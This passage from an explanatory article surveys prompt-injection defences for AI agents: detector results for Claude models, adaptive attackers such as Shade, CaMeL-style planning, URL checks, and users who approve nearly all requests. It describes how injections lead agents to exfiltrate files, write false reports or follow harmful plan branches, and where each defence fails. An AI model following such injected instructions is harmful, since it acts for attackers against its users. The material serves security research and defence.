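Detection also produced false alarms. With extended reasoning off, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 11 of the older browser test's 389 scenarios without safeguards, 1 with the previous safeguards and 3 with the updated ones. The updated safeguards let slightly more attacks through, but Anthropic reported that they produced 15 times fewer false positives in real use. It did not give the underlying rate, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the alarms were false.

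### How much came from training the model

Anthropic also trains its models to resist injections by putting injections into simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. Comparing successive models without safeguards gives a rough idea of how much this training helps, though the models also differ in many other ways.

On the 129 browser scenarios, attackers' success rate was 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 cut it to 0.5%, so the safeguards helped more against these attacks than a new model did. The clearest case is Mythos 5, where attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against the model alone and in none with auto mode on.

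In coding, by contrast, changing the model reduced Shade's success rate more than adding safeguards did. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the rate from 7.03% to 0.56%, while adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 cut it to 2.09%.

On the browser scenarios, the safeguards cut the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 50.7% to 23.6%, a much smaller improvement than for Opus 4.8. A probe reads the activity of one model, which may be why results for one model do not carry over to another.

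Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark provides an outside measure of the models themselves. Gray Swan built it with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several AI developers. The July 2026 version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen from a public competition because they worked on several models. Without additional safeguards, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. It was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

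Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also warned that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### From one attempt to two hundred

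If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At 0.5% per attempt, the rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, 200 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The formula can be checked against the published results, most of which come from Anthropic's system cards. The Opus 4.5 figures are from an older Gray Swan benchmark and appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

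| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, Shade, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The formula overestimates every time. Rounding doesn't explain the gap for Opus 5 in the first row, because even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

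The attempts are not independent because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time in one scenario and never in another, the average is 0.5% per attempt. After 200 attempts, the attacker has an 87% chance of success in the first scenario and none in the second, for an average of 43%. Independent attempts at 0.5% each would give 63%. Attempts within one scenario can also resemble each other, so a model that resists one is likely to resist the next.

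The last row of the table is an extreme example. Shade made 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 and succeeded about 15 times, always in the same one of the 14 scenarios. Its success rate in that scenario was roughly 7.5%, which would give 50 independent attempts a 98% chance of at least one success. A company whose agent does something like the vulnerable task is in much more danger than the average suggests, and attackers have good reason to look for such companies.

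The formula also leaves out that attackers can learn from failures, which pushes the true figure back up. The formula is useful as a warning about small percentages, but the number of scenarios beaten is a better guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

Safeguards sometimes did little to reduce the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once. In computer use, they reduced Shade's success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% of attempts to 5.11%, but Shade succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios without them and eight with them. Anthropic attributes the extra scenario to a single lucky attempt, and found no significant change after 200 attempts.

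### The practical case for detection

Defenders of detectors can accept all of this and still argue that real attackers face harder conditions than Shade does. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and each attempt makes them more likely to be caught.

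The defender also has advantages that browser makers lacked. A new version of Internet Explorer took months to reach users, whereas an AI company runs its detectors on its own servers and could replace one within hours of seeing a new attack, if it had a fix ready. It can also keep the detector's scores secret. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and test attacks on a private copy, which outsiders can't do with a probe that reads the internal activations of an unreleased model.

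Attackers can still practise on the finished product through their own accounts. But the company's servers record every failed attempt, so the company can ban the account and use the attempts to improve its detector.

Detectors also reduce the number of victims when one attack reaches many people. Anthropic gives the example of one e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes. If the rates for Opus 4.8 in the browser test applied, it would succeed against about 315 assistants without safeguards and 5 with them. The safeguards don't help those five users, but the attacker earns far less from the same effort.

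None of this requires a detector to be perfect or to work alone. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that other AI companies also combine detection with additional controls. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that nobody can prevent prompt injection altogether, but that defenders are "getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

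Each of these advantages has limits. A ban works only if the company can connect the failed attempts to an account. Someone who plants an injection on a web page or sends it by e-mail needs no account, and an attacker who practises on the agent can open several. Hidden scores slow attackers down, but an attacker can still see whether the agent followed the injection. Running everything centrally allows quick repairs but does not guarantee them. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, even though it made the fix on its own servers.

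### Attacks that had aged

The best browser results come from testing Opus 4.8 with attacks that red-teamers found by attacking Opus 4.7. Nobody had adapted the attacks to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might miss weaknesses specific to that model. The company does not report whether its detectors were running during the red-teaming. If they weren't, the attacks were adapted to Opus 4.7 but not to the detectors. Anthropic called this browser test adaptive in July but dropped the word in September.

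The Opus 5 test is therefore closer to a static test than to the searches by Nasr and colleagues. It is much harder than most static tests, because the attacks came from skilled people and many of them worked on unprotected models. But low scores on a fixed set of attacks do not last when the attacks change. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was near zero on the older browser test and 31.5% with the new attacks.

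Gray Swan's benchmark changed in the same way. In September, Anthropic reported results on a version with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because in the September tests another safety filter could pass a request to an older Claude model.

The largest change was in coding, where Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows what happened to Opus 5 in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each:

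| Test | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Original Shade, July | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Original Shade, September | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios | 0.39% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| Stronger Shade, September | 90.93% of attempts, 40 scenarios | 18.21% of attempts, 40 scenarios |

The rise between the first two rows probably comes from requests that an older model answered. That doesn't explain the third row, where the stronger attacker also beat Opus 5 itself. The probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. At an 18% success rate per attempt, it would typically need only a handful of tries.

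Anthropic regards this attacker as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to be as strong, because this one trained on the same 40 scenarios. That is a reasonable objection to the 90.93% figure, but it doesn't make the July figure of 0.56% more credible, because the original Shade had trained on those scenarios too.

Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might meet, Opus 5's zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The scenarios are not a random sample, and an attacker will not choose scenarios at random either.

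Live attackers would be a better test. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which experts competed for prizes by attacking several anonymized models. Four of its 12 scenarios were in the browser. But the Claude models ran without probes or other product safeguards, so the contest measured the effect of training, not detection. When Anthropic published its results for Opus 5, it was still setting up a similar contest for that model.

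### A company testing its own product

Anthropic chose the scenarios, safeguards and comparisons, and it sells the products that the results make look safe. It has also published plenty that makes those products look less safe, including the results of the stronger Shade attacker, so there is little reason to suspect it of hiding failures. It is more likely to have missed failures that it didn't think to test for.

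Testing mistakes can also go unnoticed for a while. Gray Swan discovered that runs of the Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason first. With the setting corrected, Shade's success rate against Opus 5 in computer use, without reasoning or probes, was 3.57%, compared with 0.39% in July. Requests answered by an older model may account for some of the difference.

When a filter flags a request as dangerous for cybersecurity or biology reasons, Fable 5.1 hands it to an older Claude model. In the September browser test, attackers succeeded 29 times against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and 21 of those successes came after a handover. In coding, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded only after handovers and failed against all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A filter meant to prevent one kind of harm had made injection easier, just as Internet Explorer's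 XSS filter had made safe websites vulnerable. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect each other. Auto mode stopped all the browser attacks on Fable 5.1, including those after a handover.

Outside researchers have also attacked the products themselves. VentureBeat reports that within days of Claude Cowork's launch, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor hid an injection in a document that looked like a harmless add-on. They used it to steal a user's files through an Anthropic web address that Cowork was allowed to contact. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5. Anthropic's published attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4%, but that figure was for its Chrome extension and a different set of attacks.

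It is hard to tell whether other companies' detectors do as well. In early 2026 VentureBeat compared what three developers had disclosed about prompt injection. OpenAI had published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google had described how Gemini 3 improved on earlier models. Only Anthropic had published attack success rates with safeguards on and off. Gray Swan's benchmark includes newer models from OpenAI and Google, but it tests them with whatever safeguards their public versions have, so a low score could come from a good detector or a well-trained model.

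## Designs that limit what a missed injection can do

A developer can protect a database from SQL injection by sending it a query with placeholders and supplying the user's text separately. The database then treats that text as data, whatever it contains. Output encoding does much the same for a web page. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that language models have no equivalent protection because they only predict the next token from the tokens so far. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

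David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on their behalf. Developers can fix this confusion in ordinary software, but with a language model they can only make it rarer and limit the damage. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that the task may not be suitable for a language model.

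Developers should limit the damage by using ordinary program code to restrict what the system can do, whatever the model produces. David C favors a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant would then have no powerful tools while reading e-mail from strangers. The rule would also have stopped Costello's attack on ServiceNow.

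David C warns against blocklists and against any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, but strongly supports monitoring. He recommends that developers log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, and a series of failed tool calls may reveal it before it works.

### Planning before reading

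*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this advice into a principle. Once an assistant has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow the principle to different degrees. In the strictest, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot could use this design to give a customer a link to their last order. An injection in the shop's data can't affect the model, but the design also rules out tasks that require reading data, such as summarising an e-mail.

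Willison proposed a more flexible design in 2023, with one model to plan and another to read. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, adds a system for tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

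1. The planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the e-mail and labels it as untrusted.
3. The interpreter passes the e-mail to the reading model, which has no tools and must answer with an e-mail address. The address inherits the e-mail's label.
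4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its rule for the sending tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose the e-mail contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the reading model has no way to forward anything. A more sophisticated injection could make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to that address. CaMeL's interpreter stops and asks the user first, because the address is unfamiliar and came from an untrusted source. CaMeL doesn't have to recognise either injection. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the reading model can only change the value of a variable,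 and CaMeL checks such values before a tool uses them.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo and that no attack of the kinds it covers succeeded. An undefended assistant completed 84%, and CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning.

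### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

The AgentDojo benchmark suits systems that plan ahead. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan after seeing something new. It introduces 60 tasks that all require such a change, covering shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first.

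CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. The researchers also tested two less rigid designs. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates during the task. DRIFT starts from a plan but uses a model to judge whether to allow departures from it. The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the assistant:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Test cases in which the attack succeeded |
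|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 2% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 1% |

No defence in the table both let the assistant do most of its work and stopped most attacks, even though the attacks were fixed in advance. The detectors had the same difficulty as CaMeL, because two of them blocked helpful instructions along with hostile ones. Prompt Guard 2 interfered little when there was no attack, but when there was one it discarded whole pages and messages, and the share of completed tasks fell to 21%. Hao Li, the lead author, also led the work on DRIFT and PIGuard, so the comparison isn't wholly independent, though only one of those two comes out well.

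Planning is harder still for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the planning model must not see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a branch for every situation it could anticipate, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The resulting plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo's tasks.

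An unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the test tasks. With the protected design, it completed 31 of these on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's claim that the design keeps up to 57% of performance is based on the five-attempt figure. To get that performance in practice, somebody would have to be able to pick out the successful attempt, and on a real computer any failed attempts might already have changed something.

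### Checking what leaves the conversation

ChatGPT can't follow a fixed plan for much of what it does, because its users expect it to browse freely. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes another approach. It starts with an e-mail that outside researchers reported in 2025, written as a friendly follow-up about a company restructuring. In testing, the injection worked half the time. OpenAI says detectors that classify incoming text don't usually catch attacks this well developed. The detector would have to do something like recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

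OpenAI compares an AI assistant to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company limits refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every liar. For an assistant, OpenAI looks for places where outside text could influence an action that would be dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to a third party.

Most attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI sees try to send private information from the conversation to an outsider. The model refuses most of these. For the rest, OpenAI built Safe Url, which checks web addresses because they can carry stolen data, as in EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the principle. A separate program crawls the public web, with no access to anyone's conversations, and records the addresses it finds. When ChatGPT is about to load a page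 or image, it checks whether the program has recorded that exact address. If so, the address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, and ChatGPT loads it. If not, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user and lets them decide.

A list of trusted websites would be weaker than a check like Safe Url, because a trusted site can redirect the browser elsewhere. EchoLeak got its data out through an approved Microsoft address. An address containing newly stolen data should not appear in a public record, so a check like Safe Url could have stopped that step without recognising the e-mail as an attack.

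In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red, a researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023 calls the check a significant improvement. The researcher adds that attackers can still leak small amounts of information, and that the check protects only products whose developers use it. OpenAI had left an earlier version out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

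The check also has false positives. Some websites opt out of OpenAI's catalogue, so ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to them. Safe Url does not make a page's content more trustworthy, and it is not designed to stop an injection that changes ChatGPT's answer without sending anything out.

### Wrong rules and harmful uses of the right ones

CaMeL's protection is only as good as its rules, which somebody has to write for each tool and keep up to date. A company might reasonably let its assistant e-mail employees without asking the user first, since no data would leave the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this permission to make the assistant e-mail an employee, asking them to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert.

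*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested how much the quality of the rules matters. A simple list of permitted tools would have let through 27 of 33 variants of harmful actions. Basic checks on the details of each action would have let through 18, more careful checks 6, and rules specific to the user's task 1.

The researchers then tested the strictest rules on two small open models, using fixed attacks. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, almost as often as without the rules, but the rules let through only 1.3% and 7.7%.

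All the attacks that got through involved the same task, writing a report on pressure readings. The injection made the assistant write a false report. The user had asked for a report and the assistant was allowed to write one, so a rule about actions could not have blocked the false report without also blocking a true one. With the larger model, every attack on this task succeeded.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give an office example of the same problem. A user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. An injection in the calendar cannot change the recipient, because the plan already names the boss, but it can rewrite the message. In computer use, the attacker can choose which of the plan's branches the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues showed that false cues on the screen could mislead the model reading it, so that the agent followed a harmful branch of a legitimate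 plan. Their attacks got past both kinds of cross-check they tried as defenses.

COBRA, a later system, checks the requests that such an agent sends to websites and other services. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists two problems that remain open for COBRA: checking the meaning of free text and noticing effects hidden behind a valid request.

CaMeL does not try to prevent harm that involves no action, such as a poisoned document making the assistant write a misleading summary. Its developers also found two ways to leak information indirectly, through the program's behaviour instead of its outputs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make it hard to guarantee where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

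### People who approve everything

CaMeL and Safe Url both ask the user when a rule cannot settle the matter, so their protection depends partly on how carefully users answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

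The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also explaining why it wanted to replace these approval requests with the automatic action classifier that its browser agents use, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a 5% refusal rate is too low for an operator to rely on approval as the last barrier.

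Users seem more attentive when the assistant asks less often. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some rejections must be ordinary disagreements about how to do the work, but they show that people read the plans. This favours designs like CaMeL, which write the whole plan before acting and could show it to the user once. A plan for a computer-use task, with its 40 branches, would be much harder to review.

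Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who makes repeated requests. With human approval and no fixed rules, a severe action eventually got through in every case. Limiting the assistant to one approval request per task cut this to 17% of cases. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly reviewers tire, but the limit helps because it gives the attacker fewer chances to catch a reviewer off guard.

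### Attackers who know about the rules

Developers had tested most of these designs against fixed attacks, the same method that had made detectors look strong before Nasr and colleagues attacked them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an adaptive test of Progent, with a small open model as the assistant:

| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
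| Test cases in which the attack succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Adapting the attack did not make it more successful. Progent's own developers had similarly found that adaptive attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. With the protection in place, however, the assistant completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

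Narisetty and colleagues say the result is consistent with the idea that rules outside the model are harder to beat than detectors, but does not establish it. They used only one hand-written adaptive attack, which may have been less persuasive to the assistant. In one of the three applications, no attack worked even without a defence, which lowers every average. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds its security tools on this kind of design. The researchers have not yet tested an attacker who stays entirely within the permitted actions.

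*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader adaptive test of ten defences, using five main models. With the small model GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28% against PIGuard and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which relies partly on a model's judgement. It reached 7.7% against Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most with four of the five models. If CaMeL's rules are correct, rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker, because the rules don't depend on the wording.

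### The nearest equivalent to output encoding

CaMeL comes closest because its plan, like a database query with placeholders, is complete before any untrusted text arrives. The text can fill the placeholders but cannot add a step. CaMeL's labels resemble Trusted Types, since a value from an untrusted source has to pass a check before it reaches a dangerous function. Christoph Kern, who helped change Google's compilers to reject unsafe code, also co-wrote the CaMeL paper.

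CaMeL is only partly like output encoding. An encoded comment on a web page can still contain a lie, but a person reads it and decides what to do. CaMeL's reading model may treat the lie as true and pass it on as the contents of a report or the answer to a question that determines the next step. Encoding also leaves harmless text intact and doesn't require anyone to decide who may receive what, whereas a company using CaMeL has to decide that for every tool.

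Detection is still needed where untrusted text must influence what the assistant does, as in open-ended browsing or requests such as "do everything on my to-do list" when the list is on a web page. Detectors are weakest in these cases, since an injection in a to-do list, for example, only has to look like another item. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. Their adaptive attacks beat PIGuard in 17% of cases when the user had specified everything, and in 54% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text.

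Progent and DRIFT kept the attack success rate to 11% or less in every group. But on many of the most open tasks, their rules allowed the assistant only to read, which would also stop it from doing much of what the user wanted.

A detector can also help prevent harm that the rules permit. When Aljumaily and colleagues combined their strictest rules with a detector and a method of marking untrusted text, none of the fixed attacks succeeded, not even the false pressure report. The larger model still completed all its ordinary tasks, but the smaller one completed 44%, down from 71% with the rules alone.
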